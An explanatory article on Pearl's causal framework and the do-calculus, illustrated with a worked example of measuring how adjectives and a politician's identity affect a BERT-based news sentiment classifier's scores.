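# Pearl's causal inference framework and the do-calculus in explaining neural text classifiers

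## Text classifiers, concepts and causal graphs

Causal inference is the study of how to learn from data what causes what, and by how much. Judea Pearl's framework represents causes as a graph with an equation for each variable. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. The three rules of the do-calculus help researchers compute an intervention's effect from data gathered without intervening. Since about 2019, researchers have applied this framework to neural text classifiers, programs that sort texts into classes such as "positive" and "negative". They ask how a classifier's output would change if some property of the text, such as the gender of the person described or the reviewer's opinion of the food, were different.

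The do-operator defines the effect of an intervention, the do-calculus is a procedure for deciding whether observations are enough to compute that effect, and estimation methods approximate it. People often confuse the three, and even specialists use the names loosely. For example, *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), which presents an early method for explaining text classifiers, describes its definition of the average effect of a treatment as "using do-calculus", although the definition needs only the do-operator.

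### From text to class probabilities

A neural text classifier has two components. The encoder, φ, turns a text X into a representation φ(X), a vector of typically several hundred numbers. The classification layer, f, turns this vector into one probability per class, such as 0.7 for "positive", 0.2 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "negative". Feder and colleagues use BERT as the encoder, a language model that Google trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and released in 2018. To build a classifier, users train BERT further, together with f, on texts labelled with the correct class.

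That last stage of training rewards any regularity that helps predict the labels. If most of the negative articles in the training set concern one politician, the network may come to depend on the politician's name without anyone intending it. Such a classifier can do well on similar articles but fail where the pattern doesn't hold.

The individual numbers in φ(X) have no agreed meaning, so inspecting them does not show whether this has happened. Single words are also a poor unit of explanation. Someone who suspects a classifier of political bias wants to know how references to politicians affect its predictions, and the weight of the fourteenth word does not show this. Feder and colleagues therefore look for explanations in terms of concepts, which are human-readable properties of a text such as its topic, sentiment or formality. They treat each concept as a variable that equals 1 if the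 concept is present in the text and 0 otherwise.

Deleting the words that most obviously express a concept is an imperfect way to remove it from a text, because other words can also convey it. Feder and colleagues point out that if a politician's name were deleted from an article, a second classifier could probably still identify the politician. The office, rivals and events mentioned in the article would still indicate whom it is about.

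Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers the classifier's output for one text, such as a low score for a particular article, while a global explanation covers its behaviour over a population of texts. The two can lead to different conclusions, because a concept that raises the scores of some texts and lowers those of others may have an average effect close to zero.

### The politician and the adjectives

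In *CausaLM*, Feder and colleagues use a sentiment classifier for news articles as their running example and illustrate it with a CNN commentary on a State of the Union address by Donald Trump. The commentary also mentions Ronald Reagan and Nancy Pelosi, and its adjectives range from "masterful" and "sunny" to "petty" and "vindictive". Suppose the classifier gives low scores to most articles about one politician. It may be responding to harsh adjectives, as a sentiment classifier should. But if it is responding to the politician's name or to topics that come with the name, its users have reason to worry about political bias.

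Comparing a classifier's average output on articles with and without positive adjectives does not isolate the effect of the adjectives, because the two groups may also differ in which politicians they discuss. A liberal commentator writing about a conservative politician, for example, will tend to choose unflattering adjectives. Grouping the articles by politician has the same problem, since the groups will also differ in their adjectives. A strong correlation between politician and score is therefore compatible with a classifier that ignores names or one that ignores adjectives. Collecting more articles of the same sort makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but does not distinguish between these possibilities.

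A causal graph makes the difficulty explicit. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For this example, with "figure" for the politician under discussion, the arrows are:

- figure → adjectives
- figure → text
- adjectives → text
- text → prediction

The politician influences which adjectives the author picks, and also shapes the text through topics, places and other people's names. The text then determines the classifier's prediction. Feder and colleagues draw the link between politician and adjectives as a dashed line, because one concept might affect the other or both might have a hidden common cause. In their discussion, they treat the politician as the cause.

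The lower part of this graph is unusually certain. No arrow runs directly from figure to prediction, because the classifier receives only the text. The upper part is a hypothesis about how journalists write. Feder and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which concepts generate a text or how many a graph would need, and that the choice depends on the researcher's model of the world.

### Structural causal models

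Behind the graph stands a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations with one equation per variable. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, builds the model from four components:

- a set U of exogenous variables, whose causes lie outside the model
- a set V of endogenous variables, whose values the model accounts for
- a function for each endogenous variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and the exogenous variables
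- a probability distribution over U

A variable's direct causes are called its parents, and the graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. Ancestors and descendants are defined as in a family tree. The graphs considered here are acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if the igniter is pressed, and 0 otherwise. The meat cooks to the level of the flame if it is on the grill. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. The knob setting, igniter, gas connection and placement of the meat are exogenous, and their values determine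 everything else. Each equation runs from cause to effect. The flame equation can be solved algebraically for the gas level, but turning up the flame by some other means would not raise the gas level.

The politician example has these equations:

- Figure = h₁(U₁)
- Adjectives = h₂(Figure, U₂)
- Text = g(Figure, Adjectives, U₃)
- Prediction = f(φ(Text))

U₁ represents whatever put this politician in the news, and U₂ represents the author's temperament and the house style. U₃ represents the rest of the wording, since two authors with the same subject and the same kind of adjectives still produce different articles. The last equation has no noise term because a trained classifier usually returns the same probabilities for the same text. For the upper part, Feder and colleagues instead use a single function that produces all the concepts at once from one noise variable, which leaves open how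 the concepts affect each other.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires the noise terms to be independent of one another. If some outside factor influences two variables, the researcher must add it to the graph as an unmeasured variable. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a much stronger claim than drawing one, since an arrow allows an effect of any size. In his example of soil fumigants, eelworms and oat yield, Pearl draws no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield, which assumes that those worms harm the oats only through the later worm population.

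Given independent noise terms, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents. For the politician example:

P(figure, adjectives, text, prediction) = P(figure) × P(adjectives | figure) × P(text | figure, adjectives) × P(prediction | text)

A variable in such a graph can be a confounder, a mediator or a collider. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The figure is a confounder of the adjectives and the prediction. A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect, as the text does between the adjectives and the prediction. A collider is a variable that two arrows on a path point into. The text is a collider on the path figure → text ← adjectives and a mediator on the path adjectives → text → prediction, so a variable's role depends on the path.

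### d-separation

The graph also determines which variables must be independent of each other, and under what conditions. The test for this is d-separation (the "d" stands for dependence), which examines the paths between variables. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share the same value of it. In a path of three variables, the middle one can occur in the following patterns.

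| Pattern | Example | Without conditioning on the middle variable | Conditioning on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → C → B | blood sugar → stomach acidity → hunger | dependent | independent |
| Fork, A ← C → B | adjectives ← figure → topics | dependent | independent |
| Collider, A → C ← B | dead battery → car won't start ← no gas | independent | dependent |

The chain and collider examples come from Richard Scheines's tutorial *D-separation*, which credits the car example to Pearl. If blood sugar affects hunger only through stomach acidity, people with high blood sugar will be hungrier on average, but among people with equal stomach acidity, blood sugar doesn't help predict hunger. The fork behaves the same way. Adjectives and topics are correlated across a newspaper because both depend on the politician, but that source of correlation disappears among articles about one politician.

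The collider reverses the pattern. Whether a car's battery is dead is unrelated to whether its petrol tank is empty. But if these are the only possible reasons for a car not starting, someone who learns that the battery is fine in a car that won't start can conclude that the tank is empty. Selecting cars by a common effect makes its causes dependent, although neither cause affects the other.

In Pearl's formal definition, a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that factorises according to the graph. A single unblocked path permits dependence but does not guarantee it, since the influences along two paths may cancel in a particular distribution.

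In the politician example, two paths connect the adjectives to the prediction: adjectives → text → prediction, and adjectives ← figure → text → prediction. Both are open when a researcher compares all articles with positive adjectives to all articles without them, so the difference in scores mixes the influence of the adjectives with that of the political figure. Conditioning on the figure blocks the second path and leaves the first, which is causal, open. Conditioning on the text blocks both, because once the text is fixed, its concepts make no further difference to the classifier's output.

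Comparisons like these go wrong in a more realistic graph. Feder and colleagues note that an author can express an opinion through adjectives or in other ways, and that these may correlate. If the graph includes the author's political leaning, with arrows to the adjectives and to the text, conditioning on the figure no longer isolates the effect of the adjectives, because the path adjectives ← leaning → text → prediction stays open. The comparison remains confounded unless the researcher can observe the leaning, or everything else in the text that it influences.

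Suppose the same researcher now wants to know whether the politician's name itself affects the prediction, and compares articles about different politicians that have equally warm adjectives. The adjectives are a collider on the path figure → adjectives ← leaning → text → prediction, so conditioning on them opens that path. For example, imagine that half the authors lean left and half lean right, that all of them write equally often about politicians of both parties, and that the adjectives are warm exactly when author and politician are on the same side. The politician's party then gives no information about the author's leaning across all articles, but identifies it exactly among the warm ones. Left-leaning and right-leaning authors may well differ in vocabulary, sources and favourite subjects, so the classifier's scores could differ between politicians of different parties even if the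 names had no effect on them.

The clause about descendants applies, for example, when a researcher studies only the articles that the classifier labelled negative. This selection conditions on the prediction, which is a descendant of the text, and the text is a collider between figure and adjectives. Two concepts that are independent in the full collection can therefore be correlated in that subset.

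Pearl's 1995 paper also describes an equivalent test, by Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues, that avoids tracing paths. The test keeps only the variables in question and their ancestors, joins any two parents that share a child, erases the arrowheads, and checks whether removing Z disconnects the variables being tested. For figure and leaning with nothing in Z, only those two nodes remain, and no line joins them. With the adjectives in Z, the adjectives remain too, and the test joins their two parents with a line that represents the dependence a collider creates.

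### Origins

The American geneticist Sewall Wright was the first to combine a diagram of causes with statistics in this way. In *The Method of Path Coefficients*, Wright (1934) dates the method to 1918, with fuller accounts in 1920 and 1921, and describes its purpose as relating the correlations in a system of variables to the functional relations among them. In *Wright's path analysis*, Dong (2024) reconstructs the 1920 study, in which Wright asked how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns came from heredity and how much from the environment. A correlation could not answer this because, as Wright wrote in 1921, it was "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence".

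Wright therefore drew the paths and gave each arrow a coefficient. He assumed that all the relations were linear, so the squared coefficients of an animal's independent causes add up to one: h² + e² + d² = 1, for heredity, environment and irregularities of development. The correlation between two littermates is the sum of the contributions of the paths that join them, and each path's contribution is the product of its coefficients. Wright took some of the unknowns from Mendel's laws and the correlations from measurements of the animals. In a randomly mating stock, he attributed 42.2% of the variation to heredity and 57.5% to irregular development, which left almost nothing for the environment.

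Few statisticians took notice. Karl Pearson, who edited the journal *Biometrika* until his death in 1936, regarded causation as a special case of correlation. Dong thinks this hostility only partly explains the neglect, because the diagrams were also unfamiliar and nobody had yet shown rigorously what they could do.

*Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces economists' separate route to causal equations back to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist. In the equations y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂, y also influences x, so the term ax differs from the average of y among cases with that value of x, and a regression of y on x does not recover a. Haavelmo interpreted a through a hypothetical experiment, as the change in y per unit of x when a government controls x. He also showed how to calculate the result of such a policy. If the government holds national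 income at a chosen level by adjusting its own spending, the equation for income changes, but the equations for consumption and private investment do not.

Heckman and Pinto (2015), in *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, call Haavelmo's papers of 1943 and 1944 the first rigorous treatment of causality, which undervalues Wright's earlier work. They also credit Haavelmo with distinguishing the definition of a causal quantity from its identification, the question of whether the available data determine it. In Pearl's framework, the do-operator is used to define causal quantities and the do-calculus to identify them.

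Haavelmo kept the equation for income and added an adjustable term to it. Pearl credits Wold and Strotz (1960) as the first to explicitly translate an intervention into "wiping out" equations from a model. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, they tried to establish when a parameter in a system of simultaneous linear equations has a causal interpretation, relying on an underlying causal chain that the system approximates or describes in equilibrium.

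The graphs returned through research in artificial intelligence. In the mid-1980s Pearl and his colleagues Dan Geiger and Thomas Verma were looking for efficient ways to store uncertain information in a computer. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries, but if each variable has at most three parents in an acyclic graph, 160 numbers are enough. Such a graph with its probabilities is a Bayesian network, and the group devised d-separation to find all the independencies that the graph entails. Scheines writes that Herbert Simon and Hubert Blalock had worked on the corresponding problem for causal diagrams in the 1950s and 1960s but solved it only for particular graphs. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Scheines, at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two lines of work in their book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), which used Bayesian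 networks to test and discover causal structure. They, and Pearl in a paper of the same year, represented wiping out an equation as deleting the arrows into a variable.

Structural equations are one of several formal languages for causes. Statisticians often prefer potential outcomes, the values that a variable would take under each possible treatment. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review that compares the main frameworks, also mentions an approach by Philip Dawid that needs neither structural equations nor counterfactuals. Pearl's 1995 paper in *Biometrika* showed how potential outcomes follow from the equations of a causal model, introduced the three rules of the do-calculus, and dropped Wright's assumption of linearity. The functions can have any form and the noise any distribution, and the researcher has to supply only the arrows of the graph. Without that generality, the framework would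 be of little use for text, because nobody can write down the function g that turns a politician and a choice of adjectives into a newspaper article.

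## The do-operator

To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. In a structural causal model, the intervention do(C = c) replaces the equation for C with the constant c. Every other equation stays as it was, and so does the distribution of the exogenous variables. If M is the original model and M_c the altered one, then in Pearl's notation

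P_M(y | do(c)) = P_{M_c}(y)

The probability of an outcome y under the intervention is its ordinary probability in the altered model.

In the politician example, setting the adjectives to "positive" removes the equation Adjectives = h₂(Figure, U₂). Neither the politician in the news nor the author's temperament now affects the choice of adjectives. The function g still turns the politician, the adjectives and U₃ into an article, and the classifier still scores that article. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrows into the adjectives and keeps all the others.

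### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on C = c selects cases without changing the system. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses two dice to illustrate how this differs from intervening. An observer sees only their sum X and their difference Y. The difference is 0 in one roll out of six. Among rolls with a sum of 2, it is always 0, because both dice must show 1. But if the observer misreports every sum as 2, the dice do not change, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6.

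In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) gives a more everyday example, a bet that Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. A bettor who learns that Kane chose to take a college degree and completed it also learns something about his ability. If the bettor had instead forced Kane through college, they wouldn't have learned this and should bet differently.

The two operations can even give effects of opposite sign. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant patients always survive if they take a drug, and the others always die if they take it. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant patients develop. The drug looks beneficial because 74% of those who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only the resistant quarter would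 survive, compared with 40% of patients if nobody took it.

### Truncated factorisation

An intervention on C removes one factor, the one for C, from the product that gives the joint probability. Write V for the figure, C for the adjectives, X for the text and Y for the prediction. Then

P(v, x, y | do(C = c)) = P(v) × P(x | v, c) × P(y | x)

The missing factor is P(c | v), which described how journalists choose adjectives for a given politician. For a model with variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, the general rule is

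P(z₁, …, zₙ | do(Zⱼ = c)) = ∏ P(zᵢ | paᵢ), taken over all i ≠ j

where paᵢ stands for the values of Zᵢ's parents. The rule applies to combinations of values in which zⱼ = c, and all other combinations have probability zero. An intervention on several variables removes one factor for each. Pearl notes that this truncated factorisation also follows from a formula that James Robins published in 1986 and from a theorem of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

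No factor on the right contains a do-term, so a researcher who has the correct graph and has measured the parents of C can estimate the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. If some of those parents are unmeasured, the researcher can't use this formula and needs the do-calculus to find out whether the result can be estimated another way.

Dividing the original joint probability by P(c | v) gives the same result:

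P(v, x, y | do(C = c)) = P(v, c, x, y) / P(c | v)

In this form, the intervention reweights the observed cases. Articles whose adjectives are unusual for their subject get more weight than typical articles. The division fails if some combination of figure and adjectives never occurs.

### The average treatment effect

An intervention produces a whole distribution of outcomes, which researchers often reduce to one number. For a treatment C with the values 0 and 1, the average treatment effect is

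ATE = E[Y | do(C = 1)] − E[Y | do(C = 0)]

where E stands for the mean. It compares two hypothetical populations, one in which every unit receives the treatment and one in which none does.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the same quantity in terms of potential outcomes. The effect on a unit is the difference between its response to the treatment and its response to the control, and nobody can observe both. But the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so researchers can estimate each mean from different units. How the units come to receive the treatment then matters a great deal, as the politician example shows.

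### The politician example in numbers

Let V = 1 if an article is about a controversial figure and C = 1 if its adjectives are positive. Half the articles are about a controversial figure. Authors use positive adjectives in 80% of articles about other figures and 20% of articles about controversial ones. The table shows 1,000 articles in these proportions, with the classifier's mean score for "positive". All the numbers are invented for illustration.

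| Figure | Adjectives | Articles | Mean positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not controversial (V = 0) | Positive (C = 1) | 400 | 0.9 |
| Not controversial (V = 0) | Not positive (C = 0) | 100 | 0.7 |
| Controversial (V = 1) | Positive (C = 1) | 100 | 0.4 |
| Controversial (V = 1) | Not positive (C = 0) | 400 | 0.2 |

A researcher who only observes compares the 500 articles that have positive adjectives with the 500 that don't:

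- E[Y | C = 1] = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- E[Y | C = 0] = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

The difference is 0.50. Under an intervention the adjectives no longer depend on the figure, so both populations contain controversial figures in the original proportion of one half. Summing the truncated factorisation over figures and texts gives:

- E[Y | do(C = 1)] = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65
- E[Y | do(C = 0)] = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

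The average treatment effect is 0.20. This agrees with the table, where positive adjectives raise the mean score by 0.2 for either kind of figure. The remaining 0.30 of the observed difference comes from which figures the articles are about. Articles about uncontroversial figures make up 80% of those with positive adjectives and 20% of the others, a gap of 0.6. With the same adjectives, an article about an uncontroversial figure scores 0.5 higher, which accounts for the 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30).

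Reweighting gives the same answer. Each of the 400 articles with positive adjectives about uncontroversial figures gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the 100 about controversial figures gets 1/0.2 = 5. Each group then counts as 500 articles, and the weighted mean across both is 0.65.

Intervening on the figure, by contrast, leaves the equation for the adjectives in place, so authors still adapt their adjectives to their subject. The mean score is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24 under do(V = 1) and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 under do(V = 0), an effect of −0.62. Of this, −0.12 comes from the change in adjectives and −0.50 from everything else about the article. The intervention gives the same result as observation here because V has no parents in the graph, so there is no arrow to delete.

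### Random changes to the input

Researchers often study a classifier by altering its input at random and recording how the output changes. Deleting random words from an article intervenes on the text rather than on the adjectives. It replaces g, the function that produces articles, with a procedure that may produce strings no journalist would write. The average change in score then reflects the loss of names, verbs and grammar as well as adjectives.

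Randomly changing only the adjectives does not necessarily amount to do(C = c) either. Suppose someone reverses the tone of the adjectives in a randomly chosen 10% of the articles and then compares scores by tone. Of the articles that now have positive adjectives, 74% are about uncontroversial figures, down from 80%. The difference in mean scores falls from 0.50 to 0.44, which is still more than twice the true effect, because the other 90% of articles keep the tone their authors chose.

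The difference reaches 0.20 only when chance completely overrides those choices, for example if a coin toss decides the tone of every article. In such a randomised experiment, as Bareinboim and colleagues describe it, the experimenter replaces the treatment's equation with a source of randomness unrelated to every other variable in the system.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) presents them as seeing, doing and imagining.

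| Level | Typical expression | Question about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| c) | Do articles with positive adjectives get higher scores? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(c)) | What would the scores be if all articles had positive adjectives? |
| Counterfactual | P(y_c \| c′, y′) | This article has harsh adjectives and a low score. Would it have scored higher with positive ones? |

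In the counterfactual expression, y_c is the outcome that would have occurred under do(c), while c′ and y′ are what actually happened. A version of the table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, programs that try several actions to learn which works best, at the level of intervention.

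According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues turned this rule into a theorem. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that the facts at a lower level determine all the facts at a higher one. Facts about association never determine all the facts about intervention, because for every model there is another with the same observational distribution and different effects.

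This can happen in the politician example. Suppose editors first decide on the tone of an article and then pick a politician to suit it. The arrow now runs from the adjectives to the politician, and the 1,000 articles in the table could be the same. But no arrow points into the adjectives any more, so do(C = c) gives the same result as conditioning on C = c, and the effect is 0.50 instead of 0.20. Setting the tone now also changes whom the article is about. A researcher has to know how newsrooms work to decide between 0.20 and 0.50.

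Similarly, experiments are generally not enough to answer counterfactual questions. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, a trial finds that half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. No trial can distinguish the two cases, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

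The theorem includes the words "almost never" because there are exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) mentions fully deterministic models, whose interventional distributions determine the counterfactual ones. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that for language models all three levels take the same form if one conditions only on the root variable, which has no causes inside the model. It adds that the levels still differ in meaning, since an observation concerns what happened and a counterfactual what might have happened.

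Everything that affects a text classifier's prediction y passes through the text x, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x), and a researcher can submit any text and record the score. Intervening on a concept, which precedes the text in the causal graph, is harder because the researcher must know what the text would have been if the concept had been different.

### What an intervention presupposes

The value 0.65 for do(C = 1) depends on modularity, the premise that replacing one equation leaves the others intact. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, identify two quantities that the intervention must not change in a graph of this shape: the distribution of the confounder, and the distribution of the outcome given treatment and confounder. For the classifier, half the articles must still be about controversial figures, and positive articles about them must still average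 0.4. Both conditions could fail in a real newsroom. If a newspaper ordered its journalists to use only warm adjectives, some might stop writing about politicians they dislike, and others might express their disapproval through irony or the choice of facts.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell also point to a tacit assumption that the intervention has no side effects, meaning that it affects later variables only through the variable it sets. Their example is a patient forced to take a drug against religious objections, who may recover differently from a patient who was simply assigned it. Similarly, replacing "vindictive" with "generous" in a text may make a sentence contradict the next one, and the classifier may react to the contradiction. A researcher who expects such side effects has to include them in the causal model.

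The value c must also describe a definite state of affairs. Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that "the effect of obesity" is undefined until someone specifies the means of changing it, because diet and exercise can bring the same person to the same body mass index with different consequences for mortality. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) describes a minimal, hypothetical change in which obesity takes the value x and everything that responds to obesity responds as usual, without reference to any means. Pearl concedes that body mass index is a coarse proxy for obesity, and that an action such as "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of effects without further assumptions.

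"Positive adjectives" is a loose description, since it covers both a single "sunny" and a dozen superlatives. In the model for the politician example, the noise term U₃ determines which positive adjectives appear. So do(C = 1) means using positive adjectives in the mixture that authors would ordinarily use for that politician. An experimenter who always inserts "masterful" measures the effect of a different intervention.

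None of these premises follows from the data. Schenone objects that Pearl's model never defines causation, but assumes that a graph and a probability distribution can represent it. Schenone starts from a decision-maker who can impose policies. Under this definition, education causes earnings if the decision-maker's beliefs about earnings differ between two policies that impose different levels of education and fix everything else except earnings at the same values. Schenone then proves under which axioms a causal graph represents such beliefs.

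### Variables that nobody can manipulate

Holland raised the more radical objection that many variables cannot be causes at all. In Holland's view, a cause must be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, even if ethics or cost rules out the experiment. Holland and the statistician Donald Rubin summed this up in the motto "no causation without manipulation". Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation* that the motto also applies to observational studies, where the analyst must name an intervention that someone could hypothetically carry out.

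Holland compares three explanations of a student's good exam result: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. Coaching is a cause, because the teacher could have withheld it. Being a woman is an attribute. A unit, here the student, can change its attributes only by becoming a different unit, so "she did well because she is a woman" describes only an association between sex and exam results. Studying is hard to classify because it is voluntary, and preventing her from studying differs in kind from her deciding not to. Holland concludes that an arrow from an attribute to an outcome in a causal diagram is meaningless, and criticises social scientists for drawing such arrows.

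Pearl rejects the restriction that a cause must be something people can control. In structural causal models, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Pearl's blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, gives the example of earthquakes, which cause damage even though nobody can assign them to cities. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* gives the example of gas pressure, which changes only together with volume, temperature or the amount of gas, yet people talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is. On this view, randomised experiments have authority because they imitate the do-operator.

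That leaves the question of what such an effect is good for if nobody can produce it. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, answers that it limits what feasible actions can achieve. Suppose diets affect life expectancy only through cholesterol, which nobody can set directly. Then the effect of a diet I is

E[Y | do(I)] = ∑ₓ P(x | do(I)) × E[Y | do(x)]

where x runs over cholesterol levels. If E[Y | do(x)] is the same at every level, no such diet can lengthen life, including diets that nobody has invented yet. If a diet does lengthen life in that case, it must work through some side effect. Pearl also defends do(x) as a device for calculation, comparable to complex numbers, which can appear in the middle of a derivation and drop out of the result.

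Claims about non-manipulable causes can also be tested indirectly. If a graph offers two sets of variables to adjust for, both must give the same effect. If a variable further up the graph can be randomised, the measured result must match the one calculated from the graph. But Pearl acknowledges that not every model has testable implications, and without them the credibility of the claim depends on that of the graph.

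This reply shows that the effect of an attribute is well defined once a model is given, and often useful. It does less to answer Holland's point about identity, because the model assumes that the same equations describe the unit after its attribute has changed. Changes to a text raise the same difficulty to different degrees. If we replace the adjectives in a commentary on Donald Trump's State of the Union address, it is still recognisably the same commentary. If we replace Trump with a politician who never gave such an address, it is much less clear which article would count as the same one.

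## The three rules of the do-calculus

Researchers cannot use the truncated factorisation if some parents of the variable they want to set are unmeasured, as authors' political leanings usually are in a collection of news articles. Pearl devised the do-calculus for such cases. Its three rules let researchers rewrite expressions that contain do-terms. If they can remove every do-term from an expression, they can compute it from observational data alone.

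### Identifiability

A causal quantity is identifiable if the graph and the available data leave only one possible value for it. The formal definition compares two models, M₁ and M₂, that share a graph but may differ in their functions and in the distributions of their hidden variables. A quantity Q is identifiable if, for every such pair,

P_{M₁}(o) = P_{M₂}(o) for all o implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

where o runs over the possible combinations of values of the observed variables. A single pair of models that agree on the data and disagree on Q proves that Q is not identifiable. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, state the definition for any kind of available information, so the data may also come from experiments. They speak of rival "causal stories". Smoking and lung cancer may go together because smoking causes cancer, or because the same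 genes dispose people to both. Without further assumptions, both stories fit the same statistics.

The definition treats the graph as known. The newsroom where editors choose the tone before they choose the politician has a different graph, so it does not make the effect unidentifiable under the original graph. The value computed for an identifiable effect can still be wrong if the graph is wrong.

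Most definitions of identifiability also require positivity, which means that every combination of observed values has a non-zero probability. If no journalist used positive adjectives about a controversial figure, the data would contain nothing about how a classifier scores such articles, and two models could fit the data equally well but imply different scores. Pearl's 1995 paper describes an identifiable effect as one that a researcher could estimate consistently from an arbitrarily large sample, so an estimate of an identifiable effect from a thousand articles may still be poor.

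### The rules

Each rule concerns four sets of variables that do not overlap. Y is the outcome, A contains the variables an intervention has already set, W contains variables the researcher observes, and Z contains the variables the rule acts on. A and W may be empty. To test whether a rule applies, the researcher removes certain arrows from the graph and checks whether A and W together d-separate Y from Z in the remaining graph.

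| Rule | Equation | Arrows to cut before the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dropping an observation | P(y \| do(a), z, w) = P(y \| do(a), w) | Those into A |
| 2. Exchanging an action for an observation | P(y \| do(a), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(a), z, w) | Those into A and those out of Z |
| 3. Dropping an action | P(y \| do(a), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(a), w) | Those into A and those into Z, except into members of Z that are ancestors of W |

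For the exception in rule 3, the researcher looks for ancestors of W after cutting the arrows into A.

Rule 1 is d-separation applied to the system after the intervention. If the remaining graph separates Z from Y, then learning z gives no further information about y. When A is empty, this is ordinary conditional independence. For example, a classifier's prediction Y depends only on the text X, so P(y | x, v) = P(y | x), where V is the political figure.

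Rule 2 covers cases where conditioning on Z and intervening on it give the same result. Cutting the arrows out of Z removes the paths by which Z influences Y and leaves the back-door paths, which begin with an arrow into Z. If A and W block all the back-door paths, the remaining association between Z and Y is causal, so it makes no difference whether someone set Z or observed it. By this rule, P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x) for a classifier's input, because nothing connects the text to the prediction once the arrow between them is cut.

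Rule 3 lets the researcher ignore an action that cannot affect the outcome. When W is empty, the test removes all the arrows into Z, so any open path from Z to Y must follow the direction of every arrow along it. If no such path exists, setting Z leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

An example shows why the rule makes an exception for ancestors of W. Suppose an editor writes each headline H after looking only at an article's adjectives C, so that V → C → H. A warm headline is then evidence of warm adjectives, which are evidence of an uncontroversial politician. But if somebody has imposed the adjectives, the headline is no longer evidence about the politician. So P(v | do(c), h) differs from P(v | h), even though adjectives have no influence on who is in the news. Cutting the arrow from V to C in the test would wrongly allow the researcher to drop do(c). Since C is an ancestor of the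 observed headline, the test keeps the arrow and the rule does not apply.

*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) shows that rule 1 is redundant. Cutting more arrows can only separate more variables, so whenever the test for rule 1 succeeds, the tests for rules 2 and 3 also succeed. The researcher can then use rule 2 to replace the observation z with the action do(z), and rule 3 to remove the action.

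### The back-door formula

In the politician example, the graph has the arrows V → C, V → X, C → X and X → Y, with C for the adjectives and Y for the prediction. The derivation begins with ordinary probability, which splits the effect of the adjectives by political figure:

P(y | do(c)) = ∑ᵥ P(y | do(c), v) × P(v | do(c))

Two do-terms have to go.

- **P(v | do(c)) = P(v), by rule 3.** With the arrow into C cut, the only path between C and V is C → X ← V, and the collider X blocks it. Changing an article's adjectives does not change whom it is about.
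- **P(y | do(c), v) = P(y | c, v), by rule 2.** With the arrow out of C cut, the only path between C and Y is C ← V → X → Y, and V blocks it. Among articles about the same figure, adjectives that an author chose go with the same scores as adjectives that someone imposed.

Substituting both gives the back-door formula:

P(y | do(c)) = ∑ᵥ P(y | c, v) × P(v)

The formula gives mean scores of 0.65 and 0.45 with the numbers in the earlier table. Ordinary conditioning would use P(v | c) instead of P(v).

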